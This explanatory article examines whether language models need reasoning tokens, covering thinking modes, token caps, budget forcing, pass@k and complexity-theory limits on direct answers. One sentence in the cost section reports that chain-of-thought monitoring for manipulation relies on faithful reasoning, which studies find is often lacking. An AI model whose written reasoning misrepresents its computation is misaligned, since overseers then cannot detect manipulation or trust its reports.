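# Do language models need explicit reasoning tokens? Direct answers, thinking modes and token budgets

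## Reasoning tokens, direct answers and token budgets

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it can answer at once or write out its working first. The tokens in that working are called *reasoning tokens*, and an output without working is called a *direct answer*. Writing out working makes models more accurate on many multi-step problems, and since 2024 AI companies have trained models to do this at length before they respond. Generating these tokens takes time and money, so how many a model needs, if any, has become a practical question as well as a theoretical one.

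### One token per forward pass

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. To produce one, the model runs its network once over the question and everything written so far. This run, called a *forward pass*, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, written p(t<sub>j+1</sub> | t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>j</sub>). The surrounding software then either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities (sampling). It adds the token to the text, and the network runs again.

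Every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, so a hard question gets no more computation per token than an easy one. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) argued in *Show Your Work* that this was part of why language models of the time failed at long addition. When adding 29 + 57, a model that writes "9 + 7 = 6, carry 1" can read the carry from its text in a later pass and then only has to work out 2 + 5 + 1. Longer sums take more tokens, and so more passes. Nye and colleagues also suggested that writing a definite digit forces the computation to settle on a value, which should keep small errors from building up.

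*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies of how networks read back the steps they have written. These studies found "iteration heads", components that pick out the last written step and carry its result into the next one. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical account instead, in which written steps split a problem into simpler sub-tasks that the model already mastered in training.

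### One problem, three outputs

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes this problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? The counts below treat each word, number, symbol and punctuation mark as one token, roughly as real systems do.

A direct answer might be "The answer is 27," which is five tokens long. Wei and colleagues show a model giving this wrong answer when it doesn't write out its working.

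A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its final answer. For example, the model might write, "They start with 23 apples. After lunch, 23 − 20 = 3 are left. Buying 6 more gives 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9." This output takes 32 tokens, 27 of which are reasoning tokens.

A reasoning model typically works through a problem in a *thinking block*, a marked-off part of the output, before it writes a solution. The block might contain: "Need the number of apples left. 23 minus 20 is 3. Then 3 plus 6 is 9. Wait, did they buy before or after lunch? The order makes no difference: 23 + 6 − 20 = 9 too." After the closing marker, the model writes the same 32-token solution as before.

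| Output | Working in the thinking block | Working in the solution | Final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Chain of thought | 0 | 27 | 5 | 32 |
| Thinking block, then solution | 45, plus 2 markers | 27 | 5 | 79 |

Removing the thinking block leaves 27 reasoning tokens, so a model can skip its "thinking" and still reason in writing. Real problems take more tokens. *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a paper on token limits, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The model averaged 744 tokens per problem with the thinking block and 153 without it, at a limit where the two settings were about equally accurate. A direct answer to such a problem needs perhaps five tokens.

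### From scratchpads to thinking modes

Nye and colleagues trained models to write out their working in what they called a scratchpad. For addition, they used 100,000 training examples with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned the task. Models trained only on sums and results did not, even at the largest size tested (one billion parameters), and they failed completely on nine- and ten-digit numbers. When the task was to predict the output of Python programs and the training set held only 374 problems, direct prediction got 10% right and the line-by-line scratchpad got 5%, because the scratchpad needed more data to be useful.

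Wei and colleagues got the effect without further training. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, and the model imitated their form. On GSM8K this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models (from OpenAI and Google). But only models of around 100 billion parameters or more gained. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with direct answers. Scores on problems that took a single step to solve rose very little or fell.

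*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples weren't necessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. It didn't improve accuracy on commonsense questions. The method runs the model twice. The first run writes the working, and the second adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to the end of that working to get the answer.

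The same experiments show that the measured benefit of chain-of-thought reasoning can depend heavily on the direct-answer baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answers scored 12.7% with one answer phrase and chain-of-thought answers scored 54.8%, so the reasoning seems to add 42 points. With another phrase, the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%, so it seems to subtract 2.

Up to this point, the working came from a prompt or from human-designed examples. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to produce a long chain of thought before responding. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem. Accuracy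 rose steadily as o1 spent more time on its chain of thought. OpenAI has since deprecated o1, but its design has become standard.

OpenAI did not publish the training details. A few months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, publicly described a training recipe. For the first version of the model, R1-Zero, the reward depended only on whether the final result was correct and whether the working was placed between a pair of tags. The researchers gave it no worked solutions to imitate. During training, the responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

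*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the next step, which was to combine a *thinking mode* and a *non-thinking mode* in the same network. The developers trained the models on a mixture of responses, some with a full thinking block and some with an empty one. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns thinking off by inserting an empty block at the start of the response, and the model then continues as it has learned to after an empty block. NoThinking, a 2025 method, does something similar for reasoning models without a built-in non-thinking mode, by filling the block with a dummy sentence to the effect that the thinking is over.

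Many current commercial models have an effort setting instead of an on/off switch for reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels from "low" to "max" and no "off", though the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra offers "none". Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests to disable thinking. According to Anthropic, the model determines when and how much to think, and the effort setting controls how deeply it thinks. Outside researchers therefore cannot cleanly compare performance with and without reasoning on some of the strongest models, and much of the evidence comes from smaller open models.

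### Token caps, truncation and budget forcing

A *token cap* is the maximum number of output tokens allowed in one response. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's cap is a strict limit on the thinking and the visible response together, whereas effort is only soft guidance. Other systems cap the thinking alone. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) object more generally to results that give a single "budget" figure, because the same number can describe one long response, many short ones followed by a vote, or a search through partial solutions.

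*Truncation* happens when a response is cut off because it reaches the token cap before it is finished. A model with a thinking block may then give no answer to grade, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. In *The Coupling Tax*, 98.6% of thinking-mode responses reached the limit at a cap of 256 tokens. Raising the cap does not always prevent truncation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that small Qwen thinking models sometimes never closed the block. Without a limit, these models filled their available context with reasoning and scored near zero. Mellum2's developers decided to force them out of the block after 32,000 tokens, a figure they call arbitrary.

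Forcing a model to stop thinking in this way is called *budget forcing*, a term from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). When the thinking reaches its limit, the software appends the end-of-thinking marker, and optionally the words "Final Answer:", so that the model has to answer from whatever reasoning it has produced. The original method could also extend the thinking. When the model was about to stop early, the software suppressed the marker and appended "Wait", which raised accuracy on the AIME from 50% to 57% before the gains flattened out. Comparisons under a token cap use budget forcing only to shorten the thinking.

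NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* documents a current commercial version. The software counts tokens while the model is inside the thinking block. Once the count reaches the budget, the software forces the closing tag and then lets generation continue normally. To avoid stopping mid-sentence, it can allow a 10% overrun, so a budget of 128 tokens may stretch to about 140. NVIDIA also offers a low-effort setting, which encourages shorter reasoning but does not cap its length.

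Researchers use the same method to measure how much each extra stretch of thinking helps. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that take images and video as well as text, generates one reasoning trace per question, cuts it after 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, appends the end marker and reads the model's answer probabilities. The model has no information about its budget, so it cannot adjust its reasoning to fit a short one. For several models, thinking mode with a budget of zero was 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate than non-thinking mode, although neither setting produced any reasoning tokens. A slight difference between the prompts was enough to cause this gap.

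### One attempt or several: pass@1 and pass@k

Because sampling is random, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single sample is correct. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Draw n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

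pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 samples right and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five samples, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only wrong ones. Pass@5 is then 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78, while pass@1 is 2/10, or 0.20. Putting the observed 0.20 into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.20)<sup>5</sup> gives 0.67, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased and too low on average.

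A high pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out the correct sample. Chen and colleagues describe the score as the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. One of their code-writing models solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of problems, but choosing one sample by the model's own average confidence solved 44.5%. Pass@k matters here because short outputs take few tokens to repeat. In the apple example, two complete chains of thought use fewer tokens than one output with a thinking block, so a comparison at equal total tokens may be between several short attempts and one long one.

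### What the dispute is about

The most obvious reason to care whether models need reasoning tokens is their cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price listing gives $50 per million output tokens, so 10,000 reasoning tokens cost 50 cents. The user also has to wait for them, because models generate tokens one after another. Written reasoning also has a use beyond accuracy. OpenAI argued in 2024 that people could monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of manipulation, provided that it is legible and faithful to what the model computes. Pan and colleagues report that it often is not.

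Three claims are easily confused. The first is that a model can answer without any written working. The second is that it can answer without a separate thinking block, though it may still reason in its solution. The third is that it scores higher without the block under a particular token cap. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

The current argument is mostly about token caps. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that bypassing the thinking block gives a better trade-off between accuracy and tokens than thinking with budget forcing. *The Coupling Tax* also finds that non-thinking mode is more accurate at small caps, but it attributes most of the gap to truncation and finds that the two modes become equally accurate once the cap is large enough. The cap above which thinking mode becomes more accurate is the *crossover budget*. The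 disagreement is over whether non-thinking mode leads below that budget because the extra reasoning was unnecessary or because the cap stopped the reasoning before it could produce an answer.

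## What counts as answering without reasoning

Researchers use labels such as "no reasoning" and "non-thinking" for at least four set-ups, whose outputs range from one word to thousands of tokens of working. Some researchers tell the model to give only its answer. Others leave a reasoning model's thinking block empty and let it write out its solution, or use a model that has a thinking mode and turn that mode off. Others compare a reasoning model with a separate *instruction-tuned* model, trained to follow requests without a thinking block.

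The table gives average output lengths on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. *Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the emptied block and the non-thinking mode, and *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the instruction-tuned models.

| Baseline | What the model still writes | Tokens on MATH500 | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced direct answer | Only the answer, if it obeys | A handful | The model can answer with no written working |
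| Emptied thinking block | A worked solution | 718 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) | The model can answer without a thinking block |
| Non-thinking mode | A worked solution | 1,013 (Qwen3-8B) | The same, for a model trained to work this way |
| Separate instruction-tuned model | Anything from a short answer to long reasoning | 703 (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), 1,813 (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) | This model does well without a thinking block, but another might not |

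Only the first baseline tests whether a model can answer without written working, and only if the whole output contains none. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to work through medical exam questions step by step. The model often returned a single token, such as "B", which they suggest may be a sign of shortcuts. But GPT-OSS writes its reasoning in a separate channel before it responds, so a one-token response may follow a long chain of thought. Low scores are also hard to interpret because they can depend on the answer phrase, as in Kojima and colleagues' StrategyQA experiments.

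Emptying the thinking block removes most, but not all, of the reasoning tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, averaged 3,957 tokens on MATH500 with its thinking block and 718 without it. Its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 68.2%. Since 718 tokens are enough for a detailed written solution, this result and others with NoThinking are evidence only about the thinking block. Part of the drop may also come from the unusual prompt, because a model trained on full thinking blocks has had little training on empty ones.

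A switchable model avoids that problem because its developers also trained it on empty thinking blocks. Qwen3-8B scored 83.2% on MATH500 in non-thinking mode and 94.6% in thinking mode, where it generated an average of 5,557 tokens. But the two modes share all their weights, so training on long reasoning may account for some of the non-thinking mode's accuracy.

The fourth baseline, an instruction-tuned model, is the weakest for measuring what reasoning tokens add because it usually differs from the reasoning model in training data, and often in size and age. *Path-Lock Expert* itself warns against comparing accuracies across models with different training histories. Any of the four baselines can come out ahead under a particular token cap, but the result holds only for that set-up and cap.

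### Worked solutions in non-thinking mode

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows what Qwen3-8B wrote for a geometry problem from the 2024 AIME. A circle passes through the corners of a triangle with sides AB = 5, BC = 9 and AC = 10. The tangents at B and C meet at D, and the line AD meets the circle again at P. The model has to write the length AP as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n.

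In non-thinking mode, the model's output opens with an empty thinking block. The model then restates the problem, goes through numbered steps, stops to write "Wait — this is not correct" and gives the wrong answer, 51. In thinking mode, it finds AP = 100/13 and correctly answers 113.

Wang and colleagues began their prompt with "Please reason step by step", so they asked for a worked solution. They regard the non-thinking output as reasoning that has leaked out of the thinking block, but at most the self-correction in it is a sign of leakage.

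On the full 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens and got 24% right in non-thinking mode, compared with 11,395 tokens and 63% in thinking mode. The researchers also counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and found 184 across all the non-thinking responses and 12,184 in thinking mode. The setting changes how the model writes but doesn't stop it from writing out its working. Wang and colleagues had another model classify the outputs of three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks. That model found reasoning outside an empty thinking block in 92% to 100% of non-thinking responses.

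Counting hesitation words is a poor way to tell whether a model wrote out its working. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the study treats as a pure no-thinking baseline, produced no hesitation words on MATH500 but still averaged 703 tokens per problem, far more than a direct answer needs.

A training experiment in the same study gives better evidence that the two modes affect each other. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on 80,000 examples: one on thinking responses, one on non-thinking responses and one on a mixture. On MATH500, the version trained only on non-thinking responses averaged 430 tokens and scored 53.1%. The mixed version, in non-thinking mode, averaged 2,971 tokens and scored 77.4%. Training on thinking responses had made its non-thinking answers longer and more accurate. The effect was much smaller on the AIME, where the non-thinking-only version averaged 583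 tokens and scored 2.3%, and the mixed version averaged 854 tokens and scored 5%.

Developers can reduce this leakage. Wang and colleagues cut non-thinking outputs on MATH500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens, without losing accuracy, by using more non-thinking examples and training first on thinking responses alone. *Path-Lock Expert*, by some of the same researchers, gives each mode its own copy of part of every layer. Compared with ordinary training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this cut the average non-thinking response on the 2024 AIME from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens and raised accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7%. Responses that long still consist mostly of intermediate steps, though the paper calls the result a direct-answer mode.

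Further training can also make a model reason more in its direct answers. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode, with a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. The average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and hesitation words went from 1.3 to 13 per response.

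The gain could have come from newly learned skills or from abilities that the model already had in thinking mode. To find out which, the researchers identified a small component of the network's internal activity that differs between the two modes. When they reset this component to its values in the original model, 75% of the accuracy gain disappeared. They also tripled the change that training had made to the weights, to exaggerate its effect. The model then wrote the marker that closes a thinking block in 51% of its responses, although the block was already closed. The original model never did this in 1,260 non-thinking responses.

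Yang and colleagues saw a larger shift after similar training. Qwen3-8B's non-thinking accuracy on the AIME rose from 21.3% to 62.9%, and its average output grew from 4,520 to 13,591 tokens. Such a model is "non-thinking" only in that its thinking block is empty.

### A single word can bring the reasoning back

In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B typically begins its response with "Okay". Yang and colleagues noticed that later tokens draw heavily on this word, whereas in non-thinking mode they draw on the line break after the marker that closes the thinking block. They then tested whether "Okay" triggers the reasoning. One prompt kept the empty thinking block of non-thinking mode but made the response start with "Okay". Another used "Okay" without a thinking block.

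| Start of the response | MATH500 | AIME 2022–24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty block (non-thinking mode) | 83.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% |
| Empty block, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% |
| "Okay" with no block | 94.1% | 72.7% | 59.3% |
| Thinking mode | 94.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% |

With the empty block, adding the word "Okay" closed about 80% of the accuracy gap between the modes on MATH500, 68% on the AIME and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Without the block, adding "Okay" gave about the same accuracy as thinking mode on all three. The word therefore makes reasoning much more likely, and the empty block makes it less likely.

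The word that triggers reasoning depends on the training data. "We" had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B, which scored 82.2% on MATH500 with 1,104 tokens per response. But it raised accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8% on DASD-4B-Thinking, whose reasoning normally begins with "We need".

A mode label describes how the software starts the response. The model's next steps depend on its training, and a slightly different opening can lead to several times as much reasoning under the same label. Confirming that a model answered without reasoning requires checking the output, or at least its length.

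### Instruction-tuned models that reason at length

The word "Instruct" in a model's name used to suggest short answers. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, reports that this changed in late 2025. Several instruction-tuned models now write thousands of tokens on AIME problems, including doubts and abandoned attempts. Marie's first example is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which scored nearly 30 points higher on the AIME than the original Qwen3 did with thinking turned off.

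Marie built a version of the AIME, with a new prompt and rules, to measure what models can do when they are not allowed to think. Marie compared recent models, such as Ministral 3 Instruct and OLMo 3 Instruct, with older ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B, at several token caps and with no cap. Many of the recent models needed a sizeable reasoning budget for AIME-level questions, and that budget varied widely between models of similar size. Marie concludes that accuracy on such benchmarks is misleading unless it is reported with the token count.

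The length of a single model's responses can vary widely between benchmarks. *Path-Lock Expert* reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 296 tokens on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark, 1,813 on MATH500 and 9,932 on the 2024 AIME. According to the paper, this model has no direct-answer path.

How useful reasoning appears can therefore depend on which instruction-tuned model is used for comparison. The original Qwen3-4B scored 68.0% on the 2024 AIME in thinking mode. That is about 61 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 6.7% with 1,729 tokens per response, but only about 5 points higher than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which scored 63.3% and also reasons at length.

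Average lengths should also be compared with caution. For Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode on the 2024 AIME, *Path-Lock Expert* reports an average of 12,506 tokens and *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports 5,022. The thinking-mode averages differ too, at 16,466 and 11,410. Different token caps are a likely reason, since a few responses that reach the cap can raise the average considerably.

### Near-zero scores from Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5

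So far the problem has been models that reason despite being labeled as not reasoning. The opposite error is to conclude that a model cannot answer directly when the test may have failed to collect its answer.

Basu and Chakraborty compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers, using 100 direct-answer items for each model on each task. Answering directly, Kimi-K2.5, a large open model from Moonshot AI, scored 3% on SST-2, a test of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, and 2% on GSM8K. With step-by-step prompts, it scored 79% on SST-2 and 96% on GSM8K. MiniMax-M2.5 also did very badly on sentiment without step-by-step prompts.

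Basu and Chakraborty tested whether the answer format caused the low scores. They tried a plain request for "just positive or negative", a stricter instruction to output exactly one word, and a system message with the same instruction. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on both tasks with all three formats, and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0% to 1% on sentiment. They conclude that the two models "genuinely cannot produce correct answers without reasoning through their steps".

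The sentiment score doesn't fit that conclusion. SST-2 has roughly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a model that guessed, or always wrote "positive", would get about half right. The chance of guessing three or fewer right out of 100 is less than one in 10<sup>24</sup>. A model could score 3% by recognising the sentiment and giving the opposite answer, but missing or unread answers are a much more likely explanation. The GSM8K score is weaker evidence, because a guessed number is almost always wrong.

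Both models think before responding by default. Kimi models reason by default according to the documentation for Agno, a framework for building AI agents, and Moonshot AI documents a parameter that disables thinking on Kimi-K2.5. Alibaba Cloud's *MiniMax* page lists thinking mode as the only mode for MiniMax-M2.5. Asking for a one-word answer may shorten the final response, but it doesn't turn off thinking. Basu and Chakraborty changed only the wording of the request. They do not report disabling thinking for Kimi-K2.5 or state the token cap they used for direct prompts.

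A low token cap could produce these scores. On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi-K2.5, a user described asking the model whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, with a cap of 329 tokens. The answer field was empty. The reasoning field held 329 tokens, including the sentence "So the answer is clearly 9.9", and the software reported that generation had stopped at the length limit. Basu and Chakraborty's scoring program looks for the last sentiment word or the last number in a response, so it would find nothing to score in an empty answer. An earlier error in the same program gave Claude Opus a score of 27% on a news-classification task, and the corrected score was 86%.

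Another of their experiments counts against a true inability. They gave Kimi-K2.5 each GSM8K problem with one sentence of its earlier working and asked for the answer. It reproduced its original answer for 90.9% of the sentences. Its solutions averaged 5.5 steps, so the figure would have been closer to 18% if only the last step had revealed the answer. Either the model needed very little written working, or it was reasoning in its thinking block during this test. If it was reasoning there, the block was probably active under the direct prompts too.

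The MiniMax-M2.5 results are also inconsistent. The study reports a sentiment score of 89.7% with step-by-step prompts, 69 points above the direct score, which implies a direct score of about 21%. In the three-format test, the model scored 0% to 1%, even though one format used the same wording as the main experiment. With greedy decoding, the same prompt should give nearly the same score, so something else may have changed between the runs.

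Kimi-K2.5 works with thinking turned off. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi-K2.5*, reports that the company ran one of its coding benchmarks in non-thinking mode. LLMBase's *K2.5 (Non-reasoning)* page, which takes its scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists 78.9% on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25%. These results don't show whether the model can answer directly, because it may have written out its working in the response instead of in a thinking block.

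The raw responses to the sentiment questions would separate the main explanations:

| Explanation | What the answer field would contain | Why generation stopped | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs written working | Readable answers, about half of them correct | The model finished | Letting it write out its working |
| The cap cut off its thinking | Nothing, with text in the reasoning field | It reached the token cap | A higher cap, or thinking turned off |
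| The scoring program missed the answers | Readable answers, mostly correct | The model finished | A corrected program |

Basu and Chakraborty kept all the raw responses and offer them on request, so this check wouldn't require new runs. To test Kimi-K2.5's direct answers properly, researchers would disable thinking through the parameter, ask for one word, and discard any response that contains written reasoning. MiniMax-M2.5 has no such parameter, so they would have to close the thinking block before the model writes anything in it.

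## What it would mean for reasoning tokens to be necessary

A clean test of Kimi-K2.5's direct answers would show what one trained model can do without reasoning tokens. It wouldn't show whether another network could do more without them, or whether Kimi-K2.5's answers improve enough with reasoning to be worth the extra tokens. People who call reasoning tokens "necessary" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

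| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No network of this kind can solve the whole class of problems without reasoning tokens | A mathematical proof | A network that solves the whole class directly |
| This trained model cannot solve these problems without them | Failure across many prompts and samples, in readable outputs that contain no working | Correct direct answers from the same model, more often than guessing would give |
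| This model is less accurate without them at a given token budget | A lower score at that budget | An equal or higher score at that budget |

Long addition shows the difference between the first two claims. Nye and colleagues' models failed at it when trained only on sums and results. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9, and a network can look up that column for every position at once. A fixed number of layers therefore doesn't rule out adding long numbers directly. The models failed because training hadn't found a method, which supports only the second claim.

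### The argument from serial steps

The case for the first claim has three premises:

1. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, does a bounded number of serial steps in one forward pass.
2. Some problems need more serial steps as their inputs get longer.
3. A written token carries a result from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next.

If all three hold, a single forward pass cannot solve such a problem once the input is long enough, but a network that writes out its steps still can.

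The first premise follows from the design. Each layer can combine information from all earlier tokens at once, but only in the form the layer below produced. Results move up through the layers and never back down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this by counting the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the chain has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest model they analysed and 11,662 in the largest, at maximum input length. A single step of reasoning may take many such operations, so these figures are not counts of reasoning steps.

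The second premise relies on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. *TC<sup>0</sup>* is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length, and gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Mathematical models of transformers that answer at once can solve only problems in this class. *NC<sup>1</sup>* is the class for circuits whose gates have only two inputs each, but whose number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC<sup>1</sup> contains all of TC<sup>0</sup>. Most researchers believe it also contains problems outside TC<sup>0</sup>, but nobody has proved this.

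The third premise is the least controversial. A single token can't hold much information, but it can be any of tens of thousands of vocabulary items, and some problems need far less memory than one token provides.

### Tracking five objects

Suppose five coloured balls lie in a row and someone swaps them two at a time.

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | red, blue, green, yellow, white |
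| Positions 1 and 2 | blue, red, green, yellow, white |
| Positions 2 and 5 | blue, white, green, yellow, red |
| Positions 3 and 4 | blue, white, yellow, green, red |
| Positions 1 and 3 | yellow, white, blue, green, red |

A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap only has to read the last line and the next swap, then exchange two entries. A thousand swaps take a thousand lines, but no line is harder to write than the first.

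To answer directly, a model has to get from the whole list of swaps to the final arrangement in one forward pass. It can merge swaps in parallel instead of applying them one at a time. One group of layers can merge the first swap with the second and, at the same time, the third with the fourth. The first merged pair sends the ball in position 1 to position 5, the one in 5 to 2, and the one in 2 to 1. The next group of layers merges the two pairs. Each round halves the list, so 4 swaps take two rounds, 1,024 take ten and a million take about twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

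A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of layers. Such methods exist for four or fewer objects, and five is the smallest number for which nobody knows one. With five, the problem is as hard as any in NC<sup>1</sup>, so a fixed-depth method that worked for lists of every length would prove that TC<sup>0</sup> = NC<sup>1</sup>. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) therefore states that fixed-depth transformers cannot track five objects at every length unless TC<sup>0</sup> = NC<sup>1</sup>.

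### How many written steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. If n is the length of the input, t(n) the number of written tokens and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can then solve, their central result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

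The left side means that t(n) tokens are enough for anything a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer, can do in about t(n) steps. The proof constructs a transformer that simulates the machine and writes one token per machine step. The right side limits the transformer to what a machine could do with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. A second upper limit restricts it to what a machine could do in roughly t(n)<sup>2</sup> + n<sup>2</sup> steps.

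| Written tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input, including swap tracking |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

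A short chain of thought therefore adds little in theory. For a list of 1,000 swaps, log n is about ten tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number would help. Their later work lowered the limit in this row to TC<sup>0</sup>, the same as with no written tokens. The last row also has a limit, because no polynomial number of tokens is enough for every problem in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check, unless P = NP. Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

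The theorems assume that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total length, which is just enough to represent positions and average evenly over all tokens. The positive results also assume an idealised network in which attention splits evenly between the highest-scoring tokens, a token cannot attend to itself, and each layer can select part of its input before rescaling it. The upper limits hold without these three assumptions.

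*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes finite precision and a fixed number of layers. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), the result is that a chain of thought lets such a network solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

If precision stays constant as inputs grow, the limit on direct answers is tighter. *LED* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, places such transformers in AC<sup>0</sup>, which is like TC<sup>0</sup> but without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC<sup>0</sup> circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. Tracking just two objects is the same problem, so under this assumption the argument needs no unproved conjecture. The assumption is restrictive, though, because a network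 with constant precision cannot average evenly over a long enough input.

### The conjecture behind the limit

With logarithmic precision, the argument about five objects depends on the assumption that TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup>. That assumption needs checking because AI systems settled several neighbouring questions in autumn 2026. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists some of the results OpenAI released in October, including one showing that random numbers don't let machines with logarithmic memory solve more problems. This result doesn't separate TC<sup>0</sup> from NC<sup>1</sup>.

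Anthropic's November proof of VP ≠ VNP is closer in kind, because it shows that circuits limited to addition and multiplication cannot do a certain job efficiently. But in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow writes that the proof gives no technique for handling the full power of computation, which is needed to separate traditional complexity classes.

TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup> still appears to be open. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, described it as unproved in August, and *The Lagrangian Brain* still treated it as a condition in November. If someone proved the two classes equal, the known obstacle to tracking five objects in one pass would disappear. Problems outside NC<sup>1</sup>, if there are any, could still require written steps.

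### From the theorems to a trained model

In these theorems, a network fails if it gets even one input wrong at any length. A benchmark contains problems of limited size and gives credit for each correct answer, so a model could score 99% on a problem class that it provably cannot solve in full. The theorems also don't specify the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

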